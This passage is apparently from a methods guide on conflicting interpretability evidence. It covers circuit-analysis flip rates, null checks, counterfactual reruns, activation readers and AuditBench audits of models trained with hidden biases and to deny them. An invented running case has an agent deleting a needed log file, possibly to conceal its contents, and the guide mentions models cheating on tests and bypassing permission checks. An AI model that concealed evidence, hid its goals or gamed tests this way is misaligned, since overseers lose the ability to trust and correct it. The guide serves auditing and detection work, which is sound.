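| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Score for judging the circuit | 59.4% |
| Size of the resulting circuit | 27.5% |
| Size of the resulting circuit, with claims that mention only the layers | 27.1% |

Standardising the score lowered the flip rate more than standardising any other choice, but only to 59.4%, so a regulator would not solve the problem by fixing one setting. A regulator could also easily pick the wrong setting, because the ablation method and the corrupted prompts affected circuit size the most, yet standardising either one barely changed how often the claims conflicted.

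In the last row of the table, the strictest control, the two circuits were the same size and the claims did not include size. The claims still conflicted 27.1% of the time, above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance. But the drop from 73.2% means that much of the original disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. The remaining disagreement also varied with circuit size. For claims about both layer and size, the flip rate was 45% among circuits with only 10 connections, which were a third of the total, and 0 among those with 5,000 or more, all of which led to the same claim.

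Circuit size also distorted a comparison with random circuits. When Mahale pooled all sizes, the circuits from the search looked less consistent than random ones, with a flip rate of 73.2% against 67.7%. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model, so it always leads to the same claim. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the circuits from the search were more consistent, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3%. So the search does find something about the model, but an analyst who reported only the pooled figures would have concluded that it doesn't.

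The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but not yet run it. The flip rate could be higher or lower on other models or tasks. Mahale also calls 73.2% a lower bound because the software lacked some defensible options, but that doesn't follow. If a new option mostly produced the most common claim, adding it would lower the flip rate.

### Whether different circuits are different explanations

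A high flip rate matters less if circuits that look different do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (June 2026) found evidence of this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. They kept the task and the search method fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

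The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated runs on the same kind of words. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for rare words also helped with common words. A core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance in every model except the smallest. Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to follow two rules using different components, and the tests distinguished those circuits.

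Mahale considered this objection and tested whether the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable. Pairs of circuits gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on about 60% of examples, but nearly all of this agreement was what chance would produce. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concluded that the circuits were not versions of the same mechanism.

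That conclusion may be too strong. Accuracy in Mahale's study ranged from 51% to 95% depending on the size of the circuit, and 51% is about what guessing between the two names would give. Circuits that inaccurate hardly reproduce the behaviour, so disagreement between them doesn't show that the model has more than one mechanism. The most accurate circuits made few errors, so their kappa depends on a small number of examples. The test shows that these circuits aren't interchangeable, but some of them may be poor explanations.

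Makou and colleagues changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the search, the ablation and the score. Whether two circuits conflict depends on what the analyst concludes from them. "The model copies the word that followed last time" could be true of all 75 circuits in the copying task, but the connections identified as doing the copying would change from run to run. Analysts should test each circuit on the other's examples before reporting a conflict over which connections are responsible.

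Analysts can also vary how they compare circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to random. The overlap between the ten highest-scoring attention heads, the components that move information between words, was much higher. But many heads had tied scores, and this overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random.

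Ties could produce such overlap. If 100 heads are tied and the software always takes the first ten on its list, two unrelated models will share all ten. If it picks ten at random for each model, they will share one on average. Some results in the study were less fragile. For example, when Sheng and Fu ranked their training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, repeated extractions gave the same order.

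### When reruns of one method disagree

An analyst can get conflicting explanations without changing any setting. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same model and input. In one of their examples, a model confidently predicts that a loan applicant is a bad risk. The first run lists the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. The second lists savings, the status of the applicant's current account and credit history, so the two lists have nothing in common.

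SHAP usually fills in absent features with values from a small random sample of the data, so a different sample gives different SHAP values. Hwang and colleagues tested samples of 100 rows, the size that SHAP's official tutorials often use, on four datasets and five types of model. The top-ranked features often changed between runs, even when the model was confident. This could happen while the SHAP values themselves looked stable, because a small shift can swap the ranks of two features with close values. On the larger datasets, rerunning SHAP generally changed the explanation more than retraining the model did, but on the smaller ones retraining changed it more.

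Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of the data made the reruns more consistent, but the explanations could then differ sharply from those based on the full dataset, because a summary is a different baseline. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which increasing the sample from 100 rows to 1,000 improved stability. A larger sample is safer but slower, and one of their own configurations took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor even with 100 rows.

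Analysts shouldn't count reruns with different seeds as rival specifications, because the differences between them are noise. Before building the grid, they should repeat each specification with several seeds. If the statement changes between seeds, they can enlarge the sample or average the runs until it stops changing, and then enter a single result. If it never stops changing, they should enter "no stable answer". Seeds made almost no difference in Mahale's study, but other methods may be more sensitive, so analysts have to check each one.

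### Which specifications belong in the grid

The modal share and the flip rate give every specification equal weight, and researchers disagree about whether they should. In 2025, Ganslmeier and Vlandas published 3.6 billion estimates on four topics in political science and reported that even the direction of many well-studied effects was uncertain. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) describes the argument that followed. Auspurg re-examined one of the topics and found that only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications were justified. Linde and colleagues note that the results were more stable without most of the unjustified ones. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that people also disagree about which specifications are justified, and that narrowing the set could assume away the uncertainty the analysis was supposed to measure.

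Okubo shows how bad specifications can create disagreement. In a study of a job-training programme, the estimated effect on earnings ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of about $1,700. The losses came from specifications that ignored what people had earned before the programme, an omission that no account of who enrolled could justify. When Okubo used only specifications that accounted for earlier earnings, the estimates were gains of close to $1,000.

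Other cases are harder because experts disagree about the facts. Union members may earn more partly because of their occupation, in which case an analyst should adjust for occupation. But joining a union may also affect which occupation they end up in, and then adjusting for it would remove part of the effect. When Okubo pooled all the specifications, one in five showed that membership lowered wages, and the wage premium failed a standard robustness test. Okubo then wrote down six rival sets of causal assumptions and ran a separate multiverse for each. All six showed a statistically significant wage premium. Under a seventh set, the data could not identify the effect. In Okubo's simulations, pooling also made a finding look robust even though the rival assumptions implied effects that differed by a factor of five.

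Grouping also helps in the log-file case, where each of the three baselines measures something different. The result is the cleanup sentences in 6 of the 8 specifications with the empty prompt, the warning in 6 of 8 with the ordinary prompt, and the cleanup sentences again in 6 of 8 with the warning-only prompt. Reporting these three results is more useful than reporting a single modal share of 50%. Short and colleagues make a related distinction between specifications that are defensible and those that are also equivalent, meaning they estimate the same thing well enough to be interchangeable. Analysts who have already checked that their methods measure the same quantity can use that check to form the groups.

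Leaving specifications out can hide a conflict completely, even when each exclusion has a respectable reason. Suppose the company wants to blame the cleanup sentences. It drops the ordinary prompt because that prompt is relevant to a different question, and drops the removal of single items because this method misses redundant causes. All 12 remaining specifications identify the cleanup sentences, so the modal share is 100%. If the company would rather blame the disk, it can keep only the ordinary prompt, on the grounds that an incident report should explain what was unusual, and drop the removal of pairs as too complicated. All six remaining specifications then identify the warning, and the modal share is again 100%.

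Rohrer and colleagues describe a similar case in published research. Two teams ran multiverse analyses on the same datasets about teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One found that any association was small. The other disputed some of the first team's choices, ran its own analysis and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

Adding specifications can mislead too. Linde and colleagues report that several researchers warned that people could use a wide spread of poor analyses to manufacture doubt about a sound result. Near-copies can also distort a grid, as they can a summary table. In the log-file case, the second score doubled the grid from 12 specifications to 24 without adding new evidence. Adding ten minor variants of removing one item, all with the ordinary prompt as the baseline, would turn a 12-to-8 lead for the cleanup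 sentences into an 18-to-12 lead for the warning.

For the same reason, a modal share of 50% doesn't mean that the most common statement has a 50% chance of being true. Short and colleagues stress that researchers choose which specifications to list, and how often a result occurs depends on that list. Some statisticians would weight each specification by how well it fits the data. In one example Okubo mentions, this gave a single model 94% of the weight. Explanations have no agreed measure of fit, so the choice of weights would also be open to dispute.

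Analysts should treat equal weights as a description of the grid, and report the result both with and without any option that someone might reasonably reject. They can also let other people choose the options. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025), a tutorial for psychologists, describes one way to do this. In an incident investigation, the people who wrote the prompt and the team responsible for the server could each propose options before anyone runs them.

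### Using AI agents to build the grid

AI agents can now do much of this work. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* gave agents one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left the other choices to them. Of 4,946 runs, 67% passed a check by an AI auditor. The runs that passed still reached different conclusions, and on a question about television news and political views they disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

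The conclusions also depended on the agents' instructions. Some agents were told the hypothesis was implausible, and others were openly encouraged to search for a supporting result. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the most biased prompt and 21% of runs with the sceptical one, but the prompts still shifted the results among the runs that passed. A collection of agents' analyses is therefore not a neutral sample of the defensible analyses.

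In Gao and Xiao's *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses about a stock market fund, and much of their disagreement came from a few choices. For trading volume, the choice between measuring in dollars and in shares explained 95% of the variation. But the agents tried a narrower range of choices than human teams had, so a grid based on the agents' choices would have left out some reasonable options. Written reviews by other AI systems barely changed the spread. Most of the disagreement disappeared when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but this was largely because the agents copied those reports, and agreement that comes from copying adds no evidence.

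Gao and Xiao then built a system that lists and screens the choices before anyone sees an estimate. One agent lists the options for a paper, a second rejects invalid ones, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviews the work. The researchers applied the system to ten published papers, at a cost of tens of dollars per paper. The share of valid specifications in which a finding kept both its direction and its statistical significance ranged from 0% to 78%.

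This order of work has the same advantage as preregistration, but it doesn't settle who decides which choices are valid. In three of the ten papers, the checking agent rejected the choice behind the paper's own main result, and the original researchers might well object. Neither study covers interpretability. Researchers who adapt the system could let agents propose options and run the grid, but people should review each rejection and keep the disputed options in a separate group.

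### A threshold for relying on an explanation

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when the evidence is consistent enough to include in the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. An explanation is "filable" if its modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the share of disagreeing specifications that the reader will tolerate. In the plan, Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require modal shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The circuit evidence had a modal share of 41.1%, below all three thresholds. Even the simplest version of the claim, with only two statements to choose from, reached 72.9%.

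The rule's main attraction is that regulators don't have to decide which method is right. The company must declare its options with a source for each, publish the code that turns circuits into statements, and report how many specifications agree, the flip rate, and how many runs each option lost.

The company still chooses the options. Requiring a source for each one keeps out invented settings but doesn't force the company to include inconvenient ones. In the log-file case, both selective grids would pass at any tolerance. A reviewer would need to add missing options and recompute the modal share before relying on it.

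A pass also doesn't show that the explanation is true, because all the specifications may share a flaw. A failure doesn't show that the evidence is poor, either. The full log-file grid fails with a modal share of 50%, although its analysts could calculate the agent's score for any prompt exactly. Splitting the grid by baseline raises each modal share to 75%, which fails even at the loosest tolerance. With the empty prompt, the two specifications that differ from the majority are the ones that remove a single item. The deciding test in the analysts' plan explains why they differ, which can't be learned from counting how many specifications agree.

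## Trying to settle the conflict

Two methods may still disagree after analysts have confirmed that both measure the same thing. Before calling the conflict unresolved, the analysts should check whether each method also produces an explanation for a network that has learned nothing, whether the behaviour changes when they remove its supposed cause, and how often each method was right on models whose hidden behaviour researchers already knew.

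### Running the method on a randomised network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence of a similar problem in AI. Researchers have used feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery to obtain plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

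The remedy is a null check. Analysts repeat the whole analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism in question, such as copies of the model with random weights, and compare the scores. If they use *B* such copies, and *k* of them score at least as high as the real model, the probability of getting so high a score by chance is estimated as

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

Suppose the log-file analysts train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell whether the agent deleted the file in a given run. The probe is right 70% of the time. They then feed the same transcripts to 20 randomised copies of the agent and train a probe on each. If none of these probes reaches 70%, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three of them do, *p* is 4/21, or about 0.19, and the original 70% is poor evidence that the agent's training produced anything relevant to the deletion.

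*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this check to BERT, an older language model, using 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the randomised copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers passed the check.

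The null check measures what the trained layers add, so failing it doesn't prove that the information is absent. A random network still passes on a lot of information about the input words, and a probe can use it. In another experiment, the researchers used a small model, Pythia-160M, to predict the locations of places from their names. The model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers it starts from, accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings. A report that compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited that layer with accuracy that came mostly from the embeddings.

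Full randomisation is also a weak test for a large agent, because a fully randomised agent can't write a sensible command. Analysts can use milder versions, such as randomising one block of layers, rotating the activations at the layer under study, or shuffling the labels. Several of these need at most one extra run of the model. Each rules out a different alternative explanation, so the report should name the one used.

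If only one of two conflicting methods passes, the analysts have a reason to prefer it, but they should still report the other method and why they discounted it. If both pass, the conflict is still unresolved, because a method can detect something real and give a wrong description of it.

### Rerunning the log-file agent

In a counterfactual experiment, analysts change the prompt or the model, rerun it, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs. For the invented log-file case, suppose they no longer know how the agent's score works and can only count deletions. They run the agent 100 times with each version of the prompt:

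| Prompt | Deletions in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 40 |
| First cleanup sentence removed | 39 |
| Second cleanup sentence removed | 41 |
| Both cleanup sentences removed | 12 |
| Disk-full warning removed | 31 |

These counts would vary if the analysts repeated the experiment. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from *n* runs, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

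Removing both cleanup sentences lowers the deletion rate by 28 percentage points, with an interval of about 16 to 40. Removing the warning lowers it by 9 points, with an interval of about −4 to 22. The cleanup sentences clearly matter, but the warning may have contributed to the deletion or had no effect.

The analysts can still say that the two cleanup sentences mattered more than the warning. The agent deleted the file 19 fewer times without the two sentences than without the warning, with an interval of about 8 to 30 points for the difference. This supports the Shapley values over single removals as an account of what mainly drove the deletions. The counts also fit the earlier finding that either cleanup sentence alone has the same effect as both.

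More runs could settle whether the warning matters. If the true difference is 9 points, the analysts would need about 440 runs of each version for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero. They should fix that number in advance, because adding runs until the interval excludes zero also means stopping when the result is convenient.

An edit can also change more than the analysts intended. Removing two sentences shortens the prompt, and the agent may behave differently with less text. The analysts can test this by replacing the sentences with neutral ones of the same length. They should also try several wordings, since a result that depends on one replacement is weak evidence about cleanup instructions in general.

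### Experiments inside the model

Analysts can run similar experiments on a model's internals. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) used them to compare two ways of finding the features responsible for bad behaviour. It studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. One method picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. The other used attribution to pick the 100 that seemed to contribute most to the model's bad answers compared with its good ones.

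They then steered models with each feature, suppressing it in the misaligned model or boosting it in the well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The researchers also plotted the typical effects of random features, which is a form of null check.

The result favours attribution for finding causes, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing expected, since attribution was designed to estimate causal effects. The other list can still be right about what differs between the two models, because a feature can differ without causing the bad answers.

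An experiment can settle a conflict only if the rival explanations predict different results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A model copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. As with the two identical paths that Chen and colleagues describe, a circuit containing either part alone reproduces every output. But if the input is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, while the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit that contains both parts.

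In the log-file case, removing one cleanup sentence would change nothing whether the sentences were irrelevant or either one was enough on its own, so the analysts had to remove both to distinguish the two explanations.

### Whether activation readers help predict the experiments

Counterfactual experiments can also test other methods. A tool that reveals why a model did something should help an observer predict what would have changed the behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system called CHIVE to run this test on behaviours that nobody had planted. The work came from Anthropic and its fellows programme.

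CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Another AI model reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a fixed yes-or-no question for detecting it. An investigator agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, reruns the model each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, an independent AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation of the behaviour.

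In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured results, because many of the investigator's written explanations were probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turned these results into claims that a given edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed it by at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The false claims were still plausible, since the investigator had thought them worth testing. They also removed edits that changed several things at once and edits whose effect another agent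 couldn't reproduce.

Claude Opus 4.8 then judged 1,294 claims about Gemma. In one condition it saw only the transcript. In the others it could also call an activation reader up to five times. The score below is the chance that it rated a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor had | Score |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
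| Transcript and activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the three readers helped. The result was the same for a second target model, with more calls per claim, and with GPT-5.5 as the predictor. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, with its score falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

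The main reason seems to be that the readers describe what is in the activations but don't connect causes to effects. Their output nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but the transcript usually showed both already. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

The readers did change the predictor's answers. In one success, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma had memorised a wrong explanation of a piece of code, and the predictor correctly concluded that the surrounding code made no difference. In one failure, Gemma had copied the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. The autoencoder generally made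 the predictor more likely to answer "no effect", which lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%.

Karvonen and colleagues discuss the experiment's limits in a post published with the paper in August 2026. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. Auditors also tend to use these readers where they can't run a clean experiment, for example to find out whether a model believed it was being tested. Finally, the predictor could only read the activations, because steering and other interventions would come close to running the experiment itself.

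Even so, statements about what a model believed often imply that the belief affected its behavior. "The model thought it was allowed to bypass the permission check" is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought the bypass was forbidden. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence until the tools improve. They also suggest that investigators separate what the transcript shows from what only a tool reveals. Many published case studies don't do this, so readers can't tell how much the tool added.

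In another experiment, the researchers took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among each model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tool may have provided useful support for these explanations, but investigators could probably have thought of them without it.

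In the log-file case, an activation reader might output "tidying" just before the deletion. The prompt already contains a request for cleanup, so the word adds little. If the activation reader output "hiding errors" and there was no mention of errors in the transcript, the analysts should report that this came only from the activation reader and look for an experiment to test it.

### Testing tools on models with known behaviours

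In a real case, analysts can't check a reader's output against the truth, but they can see how it performed on models that researchers trained to have a particular hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* contains 56 such models, four for each of 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

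Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran every combination of tool and model 16 times.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
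| Text completion with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside a chat. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues a reply that someone else has started. None of these methods requires access to the model's internals. They helped only when another AI model generated a wide range of prompts for the auditor.

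Results for tools that use the target model's internals depended on how the researchers had trained it. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from example conversations. The researchers also trained models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger kind of training. With the weaker kind, the internal tools raised the average success rate on the document-trained models from 40.2% to 46.9% and barely changed it on the others. With the stronger kind, they lowered it by 3.5 points on the document-trained models and 3.8 on the others. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

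Some large effects are not visible in these averages. One group of models had a hidden bias against regulating AI. On a document-trained model from this group, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without an extra tool, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 with the helper-model version of prefilling, which needs no internal access.

An auditor can also fail to use the useful evidence a tool finds. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and never looked for the cheating. Steering towards honesty misled the auditor, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

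The figures therefore measure how well a particular auditor did with the tool, and a better auditor might get more from the same output. Readers also can't use the figures to judge how much to believe a single result, because the scoring ignores wrong guesses. An auditor who names the right behaviour and nine wrong ones counts as successful.

### Turning a record into a likelihood ratio

To judge a single result, analysts need to know how often a tool gives that output when the explanation is true and how often it gives it when the explanation is false. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule,

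$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{odds before it} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A ratio well above 1 supports the explanation, a ratio well below 1 counts against it, and a ratio near 1 makes little difference.

Suppose activation reader A outputs "concealment" for the log-file agent and activation reader B outputs "tidying". The analysts look up how both readers performed on 100 test models trained to conceal their actions and 100 that were not. The numbers are invented.

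| Output | Concealing models | Other models | Likelihood ratio for concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: "concealment" | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Reader B: "tidying" | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Both, if the readers are independent | 12 | 15 | 0.8 |

If the analysts had started with a 50% probability of concealment, reader A's output alone would raise it to 67%, and reader B's alone would lower it to 29%. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.8, or a probability of 44%, so together the outputs are almost no evidence either way. A company that reported only one reader's output would give a very different impression.

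The multiplication assumes that the readers err independently within each group of models. They probably don't, since both read the same activations and may react to the same words in the prompt. The individual rates of 60, 30, 20 and 50 don't determine how often the two outputs occur together. With those rates, both outputs could appear for 18 of the concealing models and 6 of the others, giving a combined ratio of 3, which supports concealment. They could also appear for 6 of the concealing models and 18 of the others, giving a ratio of about 0.33, which counts against concealment. Analysts should therefore count how often the pair of outputs occurs in the test models instead of multiplying.

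Even then, the estimate would be rough. If the pair occurred in 12 of 100 concealing models and 15 of 100 others, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates would be about 0.4 to 1.6. Real test sets are often smaller. *AuditBench* has only four models per behaviour, too few to estimate precise rates for any one behaviour. Running the same model 16 times doesn't fix this, because repeated runs don't add models to the sample.

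CHIVE gives a real example of overlapping evidence. An AI judge found at least one clue supporting the claimed cause in the natural-language autoencoder's output for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. But adding the clues to the prediction from the transcript improved the score by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. An analyst who multiplied the odds from the transcript by 1.6 would count much of the same evidence twice.

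### Why a record may not transfer

The rates also have to hold for the model under investigation, which nobody trained to have a known behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* gives strong reasons to doubt that they do. The researchers built 61 test models with three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines when a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were still much easier to detect in some models than in others, and the training method that made them easiest to detect varied with the quirk, the tool and the base model.

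In most test models, researchers add the quirk in a separate stage at the end of training. When the team instead mixed it into the ordinary training data, which is more realistic, the quirk was often harder to detect. It was generally much harder still to detect in models that had learned it by imitating another model's conversations.

Planted behaviour can also leave an unnatural trace. If a model has a secret word, an activation reader may find that word in the model's activations even though nothing in the prompt explains it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is why activation readers did well on such models but did not help in their own experiment, where the cause of the behaviour was an ordinary part of the prompt.

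A change in one rate can change the conclusion. Suppose reader A outputs "concealment" for 60% of concealing models trained by the usual method but only 30% of those trained more realistically. Reader A's likelihood ratio for the second group is 1, so its output provides no evidence, and the combined ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Analysts should report the ratio separately for each type of test model, and say which type they think is closest to the real one and why. If the ratios fall on both sides of 1, analysts can't settle the conflict from the record.

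### A conflict that took a third study to explain

Sometimes two methods conflict because each reveals part of the answer. The best-documented example is the group-composition dispute, the pair of contradictory peer-reviewed studies that Lan and colleagues start from. It concerns small networks that learned to predict the result of applying one permutation (a reordering of a set of objects) after another.

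Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the set-up for permutations of five and six objects and found instead that the neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that move a given object to a given position. The network rules out the cosets that can't contain the answer, which leaves only one permutation.

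Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons. Every network they examined had both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern. Both teams had missed how the neurons work together. The matrices move a small set of points onto one another, and this structure accounts for both patterns.

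Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. A correct explanation should provide a faster way to prove that a network is accurate than trying every input. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed that the networks were fully accurate. The proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%, which is useless. The proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half of them. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

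A failed proof isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because the researchers may have translated the explanation into a proof badly. But the study also shows a weakness in experiments. Stander's team had supported the coset account by intervening on the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network where that account couldn't be true, the results still favored it. The original experiments could have exposed a false explanation, but passing them only weakly supported the coset account. Analysts should run their deciding experiment on a case where the preferred explanation is false, if they can build one, and see whether the result changes.

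When methods point to different mechanisms, both may be real. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers found two different circuits operating in the same network. Both circuits performed a related task, adding numbers that wrap around as hours do on a clock.

The third permutation study came about 20 months after the first, even though the networks had a single hidden layer and mathematicians completely understand the task. Few investigators of a real incident will have that long, so many reports will have to include conflicts that somebody may explain later.

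### Averaging, voting or reporting separately

Analysts can try to settle a conflict by combining the methods' results into one answer. The best argument for this is that independent errors tend to cancel out. If three methods are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time. A single answer is also easier to act on, and if analysts fix the rule for combining results in advance, they can't pick the result they prefer afterwards.

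The improvement disappears if the methods make the same errors. If three methods are each right 70% of the time and are always wrong together, their combined answer is also right 70% of the time, however analysts count the votes.

Combining results also fails when the methods measure different things. In the log-file case, removing one item at a time gives effects of 0, 0 and 4 for the two cleanup sentences and the warning, and Shapley values give 5, 5 and 4. The average is 2.5, 2.5 and 4, which puts the warning first. Adding one item at a time gives 10, 10 and 4. If the analysts include that method too, the average becomes 5, 5 and 4, which puts the cleanup sentences first. Neither average measures an effect that anyone asked about, and the ranking depends on which methods the analysts include. Votes have the same problem, as the 24 specifications showed.

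A combined score can also hide what each tool is good at. In *AuditBench*, the auditor with Petri's transcripts was better at finding models that agreed with users even when the users were wrong. It succeeded in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without an extra tool. But for models that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs, compared with 60 without an extra tool. An auditor looking for leads should follow up what either approach finds, because requiring both to agree would discard many correct findings.

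Averaging is reasonable for repeated runs of one method. It can also work for different methods if they estimate the same quantity and analysts know from test cases how often the methods make the same mistakes. In that case, weighting each combination of outputs by how accurate it was on the test cases is better than giving every method one vote.

In most investigations, nobody has this information, so analysts should report each method separately, with the question it addresses and the results of its tests. If they also give a combined figure, they should choose the formula before seeing the results and show how the figure changes when they leave out each method in turn. For the log-file agent, the reruns are more useful than any average. They support naming the two cleanup sentences as the main cause, which leaves only the effect of the warning unresolved.

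## Presenting an unresolved conflict in an audit

In the log-file case, the reruns suggest that the cleanup sentences were the main cause of the deletion, but they can't show whether the agent deleted the file to tidy the disk or to hide what the file contained. The two activation readers gave conflicting outputs, "concealment" from reader A and "tidying" from reader B, which together are almost no evidence either way. An auditor has to explain this to people who must decide what to do with the agent and who may read only the first page.

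### The parts of a statement of disagreement

A statement of disagreement is the part of a report that sets out which methods conflict, what they conflict about, and what remains unsettled. It belongs before the detailed results and should start with the behaviour and what the methods agree on, so that readers don't mistake a dispute about one point for doubt about all the findings.

The auditor next states the competing explanations in parallel wording. "The agent followed its instructions" and "the agent may have tried to destroy evidence" are not parallel, because the second is hedged and uses more alarming words. The auditor then gives the evidence for and against each explanation, describes how the result depends on settings and what the analysts tried, and says what would settle the conflict. The auditor ends with what each explanation implies for the decision.

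The example below is invented. It assumes the analysts counted how often the two outputs occurred together in the original test models and in 100 concealing models trained more realistically.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent deleted a log file the company needed. Given the same prompt 100 more times, it did so 40 times. |
| Agreed | The prompt's two cleanup sentences were the main trigger. Without them, the agent deleted the file 12 times in 100. |
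| Explanation 1 | The agent deleted the file to tidy the disk. |
| Explanation 2 | The agent deleted the file to hide its contents. |
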